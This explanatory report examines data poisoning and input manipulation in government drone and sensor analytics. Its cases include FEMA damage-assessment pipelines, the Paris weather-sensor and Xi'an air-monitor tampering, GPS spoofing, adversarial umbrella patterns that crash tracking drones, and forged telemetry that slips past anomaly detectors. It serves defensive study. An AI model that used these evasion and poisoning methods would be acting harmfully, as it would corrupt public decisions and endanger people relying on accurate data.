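# Data poisoning in government drone and sensor analytics

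## How drone data become public decisions, and where they can be corrupted

Data poisoning is the deliberate alteration of a machine-learning model's training data so that the trained model makes the errors an attacker wants. An attacker who cannot reach the training data may instead try input manipulation, which means altering the images or readings that a trained model or a human analyst receives. Both concern governments because public agencies now use drones and fixed sensors, such as river gauges and cameras, to count, map and inspect, and increasingly use models to turn the results into figures that officials act on. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security warns of both in its guidance on drones.

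Disaster response is the best-documented public use of drone data. The US Federal Emergency Management Agency's (FEMA) *Preliminary Damage Assessment Guide* (2025) lists drones among the aircraft that can collect imagery of damage, and adds that analytics could automatically identify and categorise damaged structures. FEMA applies the guide to disasters from 1 July 2025 onward, although the text still carries a draft notice. FEMA (2025) is also developing "Geospatial Damage Assessments", which combine map-based models with remote sensing and should show the full extent of a disaster within 72 hours. In GovCIO Media's *How Geospatial Imaging and IT Inform FEMA’s Disaster Response*, agency officials describe using aerial imagery to decide where resources go first and where to send search-and-rescue teams.

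Transport departments inspect structures in a similar way. Drones are in use in all 50 states, according to the Federal Highway Administration's programme page *UAS 2.0*. *Automated Assessment of Defects in Bridge Structures* (Shafei and Odeh, 2025) studied, for Iowa, the use of drone photographs with AI that detects defects. New Mexico's transport department commissioned a drone system for inspecting bridge decks from Almasi, Zhang and Zhang, who describe it in *Development of UAS-enabled Bridge Deck Inspection System from Investigation to Implementation* (2026).

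### From the photograph to the decision

An analytics pipeline runs from data capture through transmission, storage, labelling, training and analysis to a figure or map that officials use in a decision. Florida's is unusually well described. In *Key Findings for Small UAS for Post-Disaster Damage Assessment*, Manzini, Johnson and colleagues (2026) describe a 19 May 2026 exercise in which 20 agencies and non-governmental organisations in Florida and Missouri flew drones and sent the imagery to a central cell in Tallahassee. The CLARKE model then sorted buildings and roads by damage. CLARKE had already been used in the response to Hurricanes Debby and Helene in 2024, where it assessed 415 buildings in about 18 minutes. In *Deploying Rapid Damage Assessments from sUAS Imagery for Disaster Response*, Manzini, Perali and Murphy (2025) describe this as the first operational use of such a system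 on drone imagery in federally declared disasters.

A photograph of a house enters this pipeline when a pilot chooses an altitude and flies over with the camera pointing straight down. Anyone on the ground can change what the camera records, for instance by spreading a tarpaulin over an undamaged roof, and people have tampered with public sensors in similarly low-tech ways. Software on the drone team's laptop then stitches this and other photographs into an orthomosaic, a single map in which every pixel has a latitude and longitude.

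Agencies also take in images that their own pilots did not take. FEMA lists geotagged photographs and videos from social media among its common data types. According to a question-and-answer sheet from the NAPSG Foundation (2026), a non-profit that promotes mapping in the emergency services, FEMA can assess drone footage that a member of the public posts on YouTube, whether or not the drone was an approved model. After Typhoon Sinlaku in April 2026, 20 volunteers from GISCorps (2026) mapped 184 photographs for emergency managers, and administrators vetted each one. The company Nearmap (2026) also announced an agreement to support FEMA with aerial imagery taken after disasters.

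The orthomosaic then goes to the data manager, who runs the model. Teams in the 2026 exercise could upload it over a wireless link or carry it on a drive or memory card, and uploads took roughly an hour even with the phone network intact. The routes in 2024 were more improvised. *Challenges and Research Directions* (Manzini, Perali and colleagues, 2025) mentions satellite and cellular links, an orthomosaic that someone carried to emergency managers by hand, and a cloud service from which the researchers had to download imagery of Pennsylvania through a web browser. Network operators, cloud providers, couriers and anyone with a stolen password could access the files on the way. The data manager is poorly placed to notice tampering because they know nothing about the aircraft or the flight and work only with the files that arrive.

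At the storage stage, system administrators and hosting companies also handle the data, and maps from other sources are added. To save computation, CLARKE labels only buildings and roads that already appear on a reference map, drawn from Microsoft's building footprints and OpenStreetMap, which volunteers edit. A house with no outline on that map gets no damage label, even if the drone photographed it clearly.

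Outside contributors have worked on FEMA's own building inventory too. The US Geological Survey's *The National Map Corps* (2025) describes a pilot in St. James Parish, Louisiana, in which the first ten volunteers to answer a call, with two staff members, reviewed the recorded use of 12,328 buildings. They made 1,800 edits in a month. Oak Ridge National Laboratory checked a random 100 of the volunteers' changes, found no mistakes, and passed the validated feedback on to FEMA's dataset. The volunteers' work was useful because it uncovered a 15% error rate in the source data, but a sample of 100 is a weak guard against a few deliberate edits. If ten of the 1,800 edits were malicious, the check would miss all ten about 56% of the time.

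The stored photograph can go straight to analysis or into the training set of a later model. CLARKE, for example, was trained on imagery that response teams had collected at six earlier disasters. A doctored picture from one flood could therefore help train the model that an agency uses at the next.

On the training route, people first attach a label, which is the answer the model should learn to give, such as "minor damage". For CLARKE, 130 annotators labelled 21,716 buildings on a commercial web platform, and the labels then went through a two-stage review. A dishonest labeller could mark wrecked houses as sound, and a reviewer or platform administrator could change labels afterwards. University researchers then trained the model, though elsewhere a contractor often does this. Whoever trains the model controls which images go in, the code and the finished model. An attack at this stage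 can happen years before it has an effect. Images from Hurricane Harvey in 2017 helped to train the model that Florida used in 2024.

On the analysis route, the data manager runs the trained model on the orthomosaic and the building outlines. This took 3.5 minutes on average in the 2026 exercise. The data manager then inspects the output before releasing it. Manzini and colleagues insist that this inspection needs someone skilled in machine learning and that a casual glance is not enough.

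The output is then condensed into tables and summaries. After Hurricane Debby, emergency managers asked for spreadsheets and PDFs with street addresses because few had the time or software for map files. FEMA's *Navigating Disaster* (2025), a slide deck from the agency's south-eastern region, recommends dashboards that summarise damage by neighbourhood or flood zone. An insider at this stage can change a total by editing one cell, without knowing anything about machine learning.

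The officials who make the final decisions are far removed from the drone imagery. In Florida, drone teams, data managers and emergency managers seldom deal with one another directly, and the emergency managers expect the products to be right. When Manzini and colleagues trained 91 practitioners from 57 agencies to use the earlier system, only one question was about how the developers had evaluated the model.

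In the United States, FEMA must validate local damage estimates with visual confirmation and supporting documents when a state seeks a disaster declaration, and its guide notes that floods may need slower door-to-door assessments. A false count is therefore more likely to misdirect crews in the first days than to release federal grants by itself. However, an official can do the visual confirmation from a desk by looking at photographs that local staff have submitted, so false photographs can lead FEMA to validate a false estimate.

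### How a model learns from labelled images

An image model is, in effect, a very long formula with millions of adjustable numbers. Training starts from numbers that give poor answers. A program feeds in an image, the formula returns a probability for each possible label, and a second formula, the loss, measures how far that answer lies from the label on file. CLARKE's developers used a standard loss called cross-entropy. For a single example it is

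loss = −log p,

where p is the probability that the model assigned to the recorded label. Take a house with the label "destroyed". If the model gives "destroyed" a probability of 0.2, the loss is about 1.6; at 0.9 it is about 0.1. The program shifts every adjustable number slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, then moves on to more images, and repeats this many thousands of times. (CLARKE applies the formula to each pixel and afterwards adds up the pixels inside a building's outline to get one answer for the building.)

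Training does not include comparing the label with the actual house. If somebody has labelled a destroyed house "no damage", training on that example shifts the model towards calling similar houses undamaged. A single wrong label usually has little effect because thousands of correct ones outweigh it. An attacker therefore needs many false examples, or a smaller number that all shift the model in the same direction where there are few correct examples to counter them. The poisoning rate is the share of training examples that the attacker has changed or added.

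CLARKE's developers sampled training images so that the five damage classes appeared about equally often, a common remedy when one class far outnumbers the others. An example falsely labeled as a rare class will therefore probably come up in training more often than its share of the dataset suggests.

Developers then test the model on labelled images not used in training. Manzini and colleagues set aside 4,092 of the 21,716 labelled buildings for this, all from four disasters absent from the training images. The best of eight models scored 0.554 on macro F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that accounts for both missed cases and false alarms and weights every damage class equally. Random guessing scored 0.175. This is a demanding test of whether a model copes with a new disaster, but it can reveal poisoning only if the test labels are sound. An attacker who can alter both sets of data can teach the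 model an error and change the test labels to match, so that the error is marked correct.

### Telling an attack from a mistake

Poisoning and input manipulation both require intent, but much of what goes wrong in drone analytics is unintentional. After Helene, a field team reduced the resolution of its map of Dekle Beach, Florida, to send it over a weak connection. Manzini and colleagues judged the model's labels from that map invalid and withheld them. When they later ran the model on the full-resolution version, 82.6% of the buildings received different labels. In another comparison, building outlines slightly misaligned with the imagery changed 39.1% of the labels. In the 2026 exercise, CLARKE's road component marked 35.3% of the road length as damaged when about 5% was expected. The researchers attributed this to misaligned maps, shadows, dark road surfaces and overhanging trees.

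These are cases of honest error and poor data. Drift can also cause errors without anyone intending harm. It occurs when conditions gradually change but the model isn't updated, as when a new roofing material spreads through a county after the developers have collected their training images.

The size of an error reveals little about its cause. Several of these failures are larger than an attacker would want, because people would question a map that shows most of an intact road network as ruined. An attacker can choose which homes or which district to affect and keep the change small enough to pass inspection. An error that affects only one kind of building isn't proof of tampering either, since untampered data can also have gaps. CLARKE left a long manufacturing plant unclassified, possibly because its training set contains few large commercial buildings. Innocent failures are also common,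 which makes an attack harder to notice because a data manager who sees an odd result can think of several ordinary explanations.

### Who could attack, and with what access

The usual way to sort deliberate attacks comes from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Its report *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025) excludes accidental flaws and classifies attacks on predictive models by the stage at which they happen and by the attacker's goal, access and knowledge.

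Poisoning happens during training. After deployment, NIST's main category of attack is evasion, which means changing an input in a way that alters the model's answer but keeps the input similar to the original. Input manipulation is a broader term that also covers staged scenes, swapped photographs and pictures meant to fool a human analyst.

An attacker may have one of three goals. The first is to break availability, making the system unreliable for the people who use it. Poisoning does this by lowering the model's overall accuracy. The second is to violate integrity, so that the model gives answers the attacker has chosen. A targeted attack does this for particular cases, places or groups, and a backdoor does it only when a certain pattern, called the trigger, appears in the input. The third goal, extracting private information about the model or its training data, has little bearing on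 whether a published figure is correct.

Vassilev and colleagues list six capabilities that describe an attacker's access. An attacker may control the training data, the model's parameters, the source code or the inputs at deployment ("testing data" in their terms), or may only be able to query the model and read its answers. The sixth, "label limit", is really a restriction on attackers who can alter training images but not their labels. It leads to clean-label poisoning, in which every altered example still carries a label that looks correct to a reviewer.

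An attacker's knowledge ranges from white box, where the attacker fully knows the training data and the model's design, through gray box to black box, where the attacker knows almost nothing and can at most query the model. The NIST team calls black-box attacks the most practical and says researchers study white-box attacks mainly to test systems against the worst case. A striking white-box result is therefore better evidence of what a dishonest contractor could do than of what an outsider could do by placing a tarpaulin in a drone's view.

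Applied to the drone pipeline, the categories come out roughly like this:

| Attacker | Stage within reach | Access | Likely knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person at the scene | Capture | Deployment inputs; training data if the agency reuses the images | Black box |
| Supplier of imagery, storage or models | Capture to training, depending on the contract | Training data and deployment inputs; for a model supplier, also parameters and code | Gray to white box |
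| Labeller | Labelling | Labels in the training data, seldom the images | Black to gray box |
| Insider at the agency | Storage to decision | Training data, deployment inputs, queries and final totals | Gray to white box |
| Contributor to a public dataset | Storage and training | Training data, often without control of the labels; reference maps used in analysis | Black to gray box |

One person may hold two roles. For example, someone who contributes images to a public dataset and lives in the area the agency later photographs has access at both stages.

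### A flooded county

An invented example helps compare attacks by their effect on a decision. After a flood, a county photographs 10,000 homes by drone, in ten districts of 1,000 homes each. The flood has damaged 800 homes, 200 of them in one district. A model flags the homes it classes as damaged, and the flags determine which households receive relief money, without the visual confirmation that FEMA requires.

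The model finds 90% of the damaged homes. That figure is its recall, the share of truly positive cases that a model finds. It also wrongly flags 5% of the undamaged homes. Before anyone interferes, the results are these:

| | Damaged homes | Damaged and flagged | Undamaged but flagged | Total flags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worst-hit district | 200 | 180 | 40 | 220 |
| Other nine districts | 600 | 540 | 420 | 960 |
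| Whole county | 800 | 720 | 460 | 1,180 |

Even a 5% false-alarm rate has a large effect because there are so many undamaged homes. They produce 460 of the 1,180 flags, or 39%, and most of those flags lie outside the worst-hit district. If each flag brings the same sum, that district receives 18.6% of the money although it has 25% of the damage. Its share of the money is about a quarter too low even when the model has not been poisoned, so the effect of an attack is the change from 18.6%, not from 25%.

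Experiments on attacks usually report an attack success rate, the share of attacked test cases on which the model gives the answer the attacker wanted. That rate should be compared with how often the model would give the same answer without the attack. Suppose an attacker wants the model to classify 50 particular damaged homes in the worst-hit district as undamaged, and it does so for 40 of them. The attack success rate is 80%, but a model with 90% recall would have missed about five of the 50 anyway, so the attack removed about 35 flags. The district drops from 220 flags to 185, and its recall falls from 90% to 72.5%. Recall for the whole county falls only to 85.6%, and an official who saw only the county figure could easily attribute the drop to murky water or a cloudy day.

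## False readings made at the scene or the sensor

A thermometer measures the temperature of the air that touches it. If somebody warms that air, the thermometer still works correctly, but the weather service records a false temperature for the city. Air monitors, river gauges and drone cameras have the same weakness. The sensor measures only a few centimetres of air or a few square metres of roof, which a person on the spot can change. Officials then treat the reading as true of a whole place.

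Ordinary computer security does little about false readings made at the scene or the sensor. A secure connection keeps outsiders from altering a reading in transit, and a digital signature reveals whether anyone has altered it since the sensor sent it. Neither measure catches a reading from a warmed thermometer, because the reading is exactly what the thermometer measured. Sometimes the tamperer doesn't need to touch the equipment. In the Chinese city of Hanzhong, the environmental authority sprayed water around air-quality stations to keep dust down, according to local media reports cited in Caixin's *Seven Imprisoned for Stuffing Cotton Into Air Pollution Monitors to Skew Readings* (2017).

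### The Paris thermometer

Météo-France, the French weather service, runs an automatic station at Charles de Gaulle airport. The readings matter for flight safety, and until April 2026 the betting site Polymarket also used them to settle bets on the day's highest temperature in Paris. Because these bets depended on the maximum, a short spike was valuable. Five extra degrees for half an hour raise a 24-hour average by only about 0.1 degrees, but they can set the day's maximum.

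Two such spikes occurred that month. The Spokesman-Review's *France investigates temperature spikes that led to big payouts on Polymarket* puts the first at 7 p.m. on 6 April, when the reading jumped from about 18 to 21 degrees Celsius and then fell slowly over the next hour. The second came on the evening of 15 April. The temperature had peaked at 18.8 degrees in the late afternoon and dropped to 16.9 before it shot up to 21.9 within 12 minutes, according to Insurance Journal's *France Probes Weather Data Tampering After Surge in Polymarket Bets* (2026). By about 10 p.m. it was back near 16. Both spikes set the official high for the day. (Kennedy, Courbebaisse and Baudier Kim (2026), in *France investigates suspected tampering with weather sensors after Polymarket bets*, give 22 degrees for the first evening as well, but the winning bet that day was on 21.)

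Bettors staked roughly $1.4 million on the two days combined, and each day drew more than double the usual volume. One account, less than a month old, turned $735 into nearly $14,000 by betting on 21 degrees for 6 April, according to DL News' *Polymarket bettors bag big win betting on the weather*. On 15 April a trader staked $119 against a high of 18 degrees and made $21,398, according to NPR's *French police probe suspected weather device tampering after odd Polymarket bet* (2026). Those odds implied a probability of about half a percent. The trader later deleted their account.

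Météo-France has confirmed fairly little. After its technicians examined the sensor data and inspected the station, the agency filed a complaint with the airport police about tampering with an automated data-processing system. It told DL News that the complaint rested partly on "physical findings regarding one of our instruments", but didn't describe them. Physical findings are stronger evidence than an odd graph, but they don't identify a method or a culprit here.

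The hair dryer in many headlines comes from internet forums, where others proposed a lighter. Mealha, in *Hair dryer trick behind €25,000 win*, calls the claim unverified. Ruben Hallali, a meteorologist whose company certifies weather data for insurers, considers it feasible. He told DL News that a portable heat source near the housing could raise the reading by several degrees within minutes and leave no obvious trace. He also noticed that humidity fell abruptly during the second spike. Warming air from 16.9 to 21.9 degrees without adding moisture lowers its relative humidity by about a quarter, so the drop fits a source of dry heat beside the instruments, whether a hair dryer or something else, somewhat better than an edit to a single number in a database.

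Outsiders raised the alarm. Hallali had set up automatic alerts for extreme swings because his clients' insurance policies pay out on readings from that station, and members of the weather association Infoclimat also reported the anomalies. After the first spike, some of the forum's users considered user error. They focused on the bets only after the second spike, when the first winners had already been paid. Polymarket switched to the station at Le Bourget airport on 19 April but, Mealha reports, did not cancel the contracts or refund the losers.

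The cybercrime unit of the Paris prosecutor's office opened an investigation on 4 May and gave it to the national office for combating cybercrime, according to *Promotion of illegal gambling services* (2026). In this notice of 17 July, the French gambling regulator, ANJ, explained why it had ordered internet providers to block Polymarket the day before. ANJ still wrote only that the weather sensors "may have been hacked", and it named no suspect in describing the investigation.

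### Cotton in Xi'an's air monitors

The Xi'an case is better established because it ended in convictions. According to a summary of the judgment published by InforMEA, a United Nations portal for environmental law, the case concerned an air-quality station in the city's Chang'an district. The station sent its readings every hour to the national monitoring centre in Beijing, which published them live. A contractor maintained the station for the environment ministry, and local officials were not allowed in.

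On 4 February 2016 the station moved to a university roof. Li Sen, who headed the district's air-monitoring unit, used the move to get hold of the key and memorise the password. He and his subordinates then stuffed the sampling devices with cotton, which filtered out particles. The instruments still measured the air that reached them, and the connection to Beijing still worked.

Court papers count 28 acts of tampering in February and early March 2016, according to Caixin's *Court Papers Reveal How Officials Faked Xi’an Air Pollution Readings* (2018). The article itemises only 24 of them, 12 by Li and 12 by three subordinates acting on his instructions. (InforMEA dates the break-ins from March to June, which can't be right for all of them, since the same summary lists distorted readings from 18 February.)

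The motive was career pressure. He Limin, director of the district's environmental protection bureau, told the court that performance reviews depended closely on pollution readings. Li testified that He Limin had pressed him about high readings as early as April 2015. Li also said he had sent He Limin a photograph of a sampling device and explained how to tamper with it. He Limin argued that he had merely acquiesced, but the court convicted him.

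The national centre found the fraud during an audit on 5 March, when it noticed unusually low figures. The court then relied on a comparison with nearby stations. These are the readings for PM10, airborne particles up to 10 micrometres across:

| Period | Chang'an station | Nearby stations, average |
|---|---|---|
| 5 March, 7 to 10 p.m. | 361 to 213 (down 41%) | 316 to 361 (up 14%) |
| 6 March, 4 to 5 p.m. | 188 to 426 (up 127%) | 318 to 310 (down 2.5%) |
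| 6 March, 5 to 7 p.m. | 426 to 309 (down 27%) | 310 to 304 (down 2%) |

At 10 p.m. on 5 March, and again at 4 p.m. the next day, the station's readings were about 41% below those of neighbouring stations. They jumped an hour later, as one would expect if somebody had removed the cotton. Two of the subordinates went back on 7 and 9 March to delete surveillance footage.

The first distorted readings were 16 days old by the time of the audit. The ministry used the false data in its air-quality rankings of 74 cities for February, March and the first quarter, and reported those rankings to the State Council, China's cabinet. Economists have compared Chinese air data from before and after the introduction of automatic monitoring, which was harder for local officials to falsify. In Xi'an, however, anyone with a key could still reach the automatic station's air inlet.

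In June 2017 the court sentenced Li to 22 months in prison, He to 19 and the three others to 16, 15 and 15 months. (Caixin reported 17 months for He.) The court convicted them of disrupting a computer information system, reasoning that the sampling device was part of the system, so blocking its airflow made the system malfunction even though nobody had altered any software. The French complaint uses a similar legal category.

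A separate case in Yanliang, another district of Xi'an, ended in two more prison sentences. Zhang Feng, who ran the district's monitoring stations, carried two sampling devices out of view of the security cameras and put cotton balls inside them. At 1 p.m. on 24 February 2016, the affected site recorded about 15 micrograms of fine particles per cubic metre, while other sites in the district recorded more than four times as much.

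### How a false reading would reach a training set

None of these government cases involved a drone or a trained model, so they are not evidence of how a model would have behaved. They are good evidence that people will tamper with public sensors when a reading is worth money or a promotion, and that crude methods can work for days or weeks.

A false reading can still reach a model in two steps. The station's readings go into an archive, and a developer later uses the archive as training data. Suppose a model is trained to predict the day's highest temperature from the morning's weather. The archived high is the label, so the label for 15 April 2026 would be 21.9 degrees instead of 18.8 unless somebody had corrected the entry. Training on it would push the model slightly towards predicting a higher temperature than the weather justified. Two bad days in ten years of daily records make a poisoning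 rate of about 0.05%, and their effect on an ordinary forecast would probably be too small to notice.

The tampering in Xi'an would have been more troublesome. The PM10 anomalies the court listed cover 150 hours, or 1.7% of the year. More importantly, the officials tampered when pollution was high. A model learning to predict severe smog has relatively few examples, and this station would have recorded some of the worst hours as moderate.

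Officials who falsify readings only to improve a ranking are manipulating an input, and any damage to a model later trained on those readings is a side effect. The developer still has to find the bad rows, just as if someone had poisoned the archive deliberately.

Drone images can introduce false labels in the same way. If an agency reuses a photograph of a tarpaulin on a sound roof, an annotator may honestly label the roof "damaged", and no reviewer could correct the label from the picture.

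### Props, paint and patterns in front of a drone

A tarpaulin over an undamaged roof can fool people as well as models, because owners of damaged roofs use tarpaulins. A dummy vehicle in a car park, netting over an unauthorised extension, or a dark line painted across a bridge deck to imitate a crack can also fool both. These tricks require no knowledge of the model, but they fail once an inspector visits the site and lifts the tarpaulin or taps the concrete.

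The labour needed to create these false readings limits their scale. In the flooded county from the earlier example, suppose the owners of 40 undamaged homes in one of the nine less affected districts put out tarpaulins. The model would have wrongly flagged about two of those homes anyway, so even if every tarpaulin gets its home flagged, the district gains only about 38 flags on top of an average of about 107. Its relief money rises by roughly a third, while the worst-hit district's share of the county total falls only from 18.6% to 18.1%. All 40 households would have to take part, and any of them could reveal the scheme.

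A pattern designed to fool a vision model is a different kind of deception because it may mean nothing to a person. In *FlyTrap*, a paper for the 2026 NDSS security conference, Xie, Fakih and colleagues (2025) tested such a pattern on drones that automatically follow a person. US police departments use drones with this ability. The software draws a box around the person in each video frame and moves the drone to keep the box at its original size. If the box shrinks, the software infers that the person is moving away and flies the drone closer.

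The researchers printed patterns on umbrellas that make the tracking model draw its box around a small part of the umbrella. The geometry is simple, since an object's apparent length is inversely proportional to its distance. If the drone starts at distance d₀, it stops at

d = λ × r × d₀,

where r is the length of the false box as a fraction of the umbrella's, and λ is the umbrella's size divided by the person's. With an umbrella as large as the person (λ = 1) and a box half the umbrella's length, a drone that starts 12 metres away closes to 6. For a crash, the pattern has to shrink the box further as the drone approaches, so the team optimised some patterns on simulated images from a series of decreasing distances.

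The attack's success depended heavily on what the attackers knew. On recorded video, when the attackers had full knowledge of the tracking model, the optimised patterns succeeded 53.6% of the time on average across lenient and strict definitions of success, compared with 36.0% for an umbrella bearing a photograph of the tracked person. When both the person and the location were new, the rates fell to 34.0% for the patterns and 12.6% for the photograph. Against a model other than the one they were built for, the same patterns succeeded only 4.0% of the time, although a simpler set, some of which came to resemble a standing person, succeeded 13.1% of the time.

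Xie and colleagues also report 100% success in physical tests with full knowledge of the model, but in those tests an experimenter carried the drone towards the umbrella by hand until the box regained its original size. Some runs began within nine metres, the distance at which the researchers assumed a net gun could capture the drone, so success in those runs wasn't much of an achievement. The crash results are more informative. Only the patterns optimised for decreasing distances brought the drone within half a metre, and they did so every time.

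Real flights with commercial drones, whose software the researchers didn't know, gave mixed results:

| Drone, 10 flights each | Starting distance | Within 9 m | Within 6 m | Crash range (0.5 m) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DJI Mini 4 Pro | 12 m | 6 | 3 | 0 |
| DJI Neo | about 2 m | not applicable | not applicable | 6 |
| HoverAir X1 | about 2 m | not applicable | not applicable | 8 |

Only the umbrella with a roughly human shape in its pattern fooled all three. With only ten flights, six successes are compatible with a true success rate from about 26% to 88%. The result still matters because it occurred outdoors, on products anyone can buy, without inside knowledge.

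Automatic checks were also unreliable against the umbrella. One existing defence looks for boxes that don't move or change shape as a pedestrian's would. It raised an alarm in 60.7% of cases against the basic pattern, but in only 2.8% once the researchers had designed the pattern to evade it. Another defence compares the tracker with separate models that detect objects and body poses. Its alarm rate fell only to 52.4%, but an ordinary umbrella set it off 66.3% of the time, so an operator would soon learn to ignore it. Of 200 survey participants, only 5.9% found the pattern suspicious.

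*FlyTrap* measures how close a drone flies. It doesn't show that an umbrella can change a count of damaged homes, and a mapping drone on fixed flight lines doesn't follow a person. For a public survey, the closest equivalent would be losing a drone and having a gap in the data. An object at the scene could also trigger a backdoor, but only if an attacker had already tampered with the model or its training data.

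### False satellite-navigation signals

A genuine image can still mislead if it is mapped to the wrong place. A drone's receiver works out its position from how long signals take to arrive from several satellites. These signals are weak by the time they reach the ground, so a nearby transmitter can drown them out with counterfeit ones. Radio waves travel about 30 metres in 100 billionths of a second, so very small timing errors cause large position errors.

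A false signal might shift a drone's calculated position 30 metres to the east. If a pilot is steering by sight, the drone stays on course but tags its photographs with coordinates 30 metres too far east. If the autopilot is following a planned route, it compensates by flying 30 metres too far west, so the photographs carry the planned coordinates but show the wrong ground. The offset between the photographs and the map is the same in both cases, and on a street with plots 15 metres wide, damage to one house would appear two doors away.

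The district's total of damaged homes might hardly change, since most of them would still be mapped inside the district, but a list of addresses for rescue crews or relief payments would be badly wrong. The shift also looks like the accidental misalignment that disrupted CLARKE's labels in Florida, so a data manager has little reason to suspect a transmitter.

Survey teams can lay out markers whose coordinates they have measured independently, or compare the new map with an older one. A uniform 30-metre shift should be obvious against either. The shift will not show against an older map that the same false signal affected, or against markers located with a receiver that was picking up that signal. Agreement between a drone's own instruments is weaker assurance. *Stealthy Perception-based Attacks on Unmanned Aerial Vehicles* (Khazraei, Meng and Pajic, 2023) showed in simulations that falsifying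 the camera images and position data consistently could misdirect a drone without triggering its anomaly detectors.

### Comparing a sensor with its neighbours

In both Paris and Xi'an, the most telling evidence was that nearby stations disagreed. An agency can automate that comparison. Suppose that four neighbouring thermometers read 17.6, 17.9, 18.1 and 18.4 degrees while a fifth reads 22. The median of the four neighbours is 18.0. They differ from it by 0.4, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.4 degrees, and the median of those differences, called the median absolute deviation or MAD, is 0.25. Statisticians multiply the MAD by 1.4826 so that it matches the standard deviation when data follow a bell curve, which here gives about 0.37. The score of the suspect reading is then

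(22 − 18.0) / 0.37 ≈ 11.

A common practice is to investigate anything above about 3.5, so this reading stands out clearly.

The more common method, counting standard deviations from the mean of all five readings, would miss the false reading. The mean is 18.8 and the standard deviation is 1.81, so the suspect reading is only about 1.8 standard deviations from the mean, because it has pulled the mean towards itself and inflated the spread. No reading in a group of five can lie more than 1.79 standard deviations from the group's mean, however extreme it is.

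The median also tolerates a corrupted neighbour. If another false 22 replaces the 18.4, the suspect's score is still 11. If a third replaces the 18.1, half of the neighbours are false, the median rises to 19.95 and the scaled MAD to about 3.0, and the suspect's score falls to 0.7, so its false reading looks normal. Several stations can be corrupted at once without any coordination. On 24 February 2016 the Chang'an and Yanliang stations were both under-reporting, in two separate frauds, because officials in both districts faced the same pressure. An agency should therefore prefer neighbours whose operators have different incentives, even if those stations are a little further away.

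False readings are harder to detect in sparse networks. When a sensor has only one neighbour and the two disagree, analysts can't tell from the readings alone which is wrong. With two distant neighbours at 17 and 19 degrees, the median is still 18, but the scaled MAD is about 1.5 and a reading of 22 scores only 2.7. Many river gauges have no close neighbour at all. Comparing changes instead of levels helps where sites differ permanently, for instance in altitude. The Xi'an court did this when it compared a 41% fall with a 14% rise.

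Very close agreement between neighbours causes the opposite problem, false alarms. If the four neighbours read 17.9, 18.0, 18.0 and 18.1, a genuine reading of 18.4 scores more than 5. Setting a minimum spread of, say, half a degree prevents most of these false alarms. It also lets an attacker introduce a larger error, because at a threshold of 3.5 any reading within 1.75 degrees of the median passes. Even with the original spread of 0.37, an error of up to 1.3 degrees would pass, which is more than enough to decide a bet on whole degrees.

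The sensor closest to a real chemical leak, fire or cloudburst may be the only one that detects it, and software that automatically deleted outliers would delete the warning. It is safer to keep the reading, mark it as unconfirmed and send someone to look. The agency can wait for that visit before it makes an automatic payment, but it may have to order an evacuation sooner.

The method transfers poorly to drone photographs. A survey may capture the same roof in a dozen overlapping frames, but they all show the same tarpaulin, so their agreement adds no independent evidence. Neighbouring houses aren't much of a guide either, because flood and wind damage can differ from one plot to the next. A useful comparison needs a source the tarpaulin hasn't affected, such as an image from before the owner put it up, a water-level record or a visit to the house.

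## Data altered in transit, in storage or by suppliers

Someone can alter an accurate drone photograph before a model is trained on it. Along the way, the file may cross a radio link, sit on several servers and pass through companies that the agency has never inspected. Tampering at these stages takes more access than changing the scene itself, for example by spreading a tarpaulin, but one short program can alter ten thousand images as easily as ten. Software can check whether a file has changed, and most defences at these stages rely on that check.

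The basic tool for detecting altered data is a cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint computed from a file. SHA-256, a common hash, turns a file of any size into 64 characters. The fingerprint of the word "hello" begins 2cf24dba, and that of "Hello" begins 185f8db3. Changing a single pixel of a photograph alters its fingerprint just as thoroughly, and there is no publicly known practical way to make a second file with the same fingerprint.

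A hash doesn't identify who computed it, so someone who swaps a photograph can swap in the new photograph's hash as well. A digital signature prevents this. The sender's device uses a secret number, called the private key, to compute a signature from the hash. The receiver recomputes the hash from the file that arrived and uses the matching public key to check it against the signature. The check fails if anyone has changed the file, or if the signer didn't have the private key.

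### Replayed and injected video

Esquivel Morel, Murry and colleagues tried these tools on drone video in *Enhancing Drone Video Analytics Security Management using an AERPAW Testbed*. AERPAW is a US research network for testing drones and wireless links. In the experiment, a large drone followed a planned route and sent video from three waypoints to a fixed base station. Two waypoints were out of radio range, so the drone had to fly back towards the station to deliver what it had recorded. The drone communicated through MAVLink, an open drone protocol that by default neither encrypts messages nor verifies who sent them.

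In a replay attack, someone records packets, the small units in which a network sends data, and transmits them again. An operator watching what appears to be a live feed might then see a dry road when the road actually flooded ten minutes ago. To prevent this, the researchers numbered each packet by its video frame and its position within that frame. The receiver accepted a packet only if its number was higher than any already received. In the test, a simulated attacker duplicated every packet for ten seconds, and the receiver rejected the copies.

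The signature has to cover the packet's counter number as well as the picture, because otherwise an attacker can write a higher number on an old packet. If the count restarts with each flight and the key stays the same, signed video from an earlier flight would pass as current. Including a flight identifier in the signed data prevents this.

In an injection attack, the attacker adds their own packets, for instance to cover up an intrusion or draw attention to the wrong place. The researchers injected three fake frames for every real one. With signatures switched on, the receiver checked each packet and dropped those that failed. This was an easy test, since the fake frames carried an empty signature. An attacker who had copied the private key from a captured drone could sign fake frames that would pass the check.

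The team also trained five standard models to recognise attacks from patterns in network traffic, without checking signatures. The models caught at least 94% of replayed packets but only 44% to 58% of injected ones, depending on the model and how the researchers balanced the training data. An agency that can sign its video has little reason to rely on pattern recognition.

Signing with ECDSA, a common signature method, reduced the rate at which the drone sent frames by 19.06%, but lengthened the mission by only 0.93% with a small video and 2.26% with a large one. At that lower rate the same video takes about 23.5% longer to send, so the drone must have spent only about 4% of the small-video mission and 10% of the large-video mission transmitting. A fire service that streams video continuously would notice the full drop in frame rate, while a mapping team that brings its photographs back on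 a memory card can sign each file once and would hardly notice the delay. Encryption also had little effect on mission time, but its main purpose is to keep outsiders from watching.

Someone who steals the drone gets both the stored images and the key. To detect a theft in flight, the researchers' software checks whether the drone is still near the straight line between two waypoints. The formula measures the distance to a line that extends beyond both waypoints, so it would miss a thief who flew the drone straight past its destination.

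### Forged motion readings

Drones also send readings from their own instruments, and some operators use software that raises an alarm when those readings look abnormal. In *Deceptive Skies*, Uludag, Veksler and colleagues (2024) tried to get forged readings past two such detectors. They used a generative adversarial network, which trains two models against each other. The generator turns random numbers into fake readings, and the discriminator classifies readings as real or fake. Both models improve during training until the fakes closely resemble the real data.

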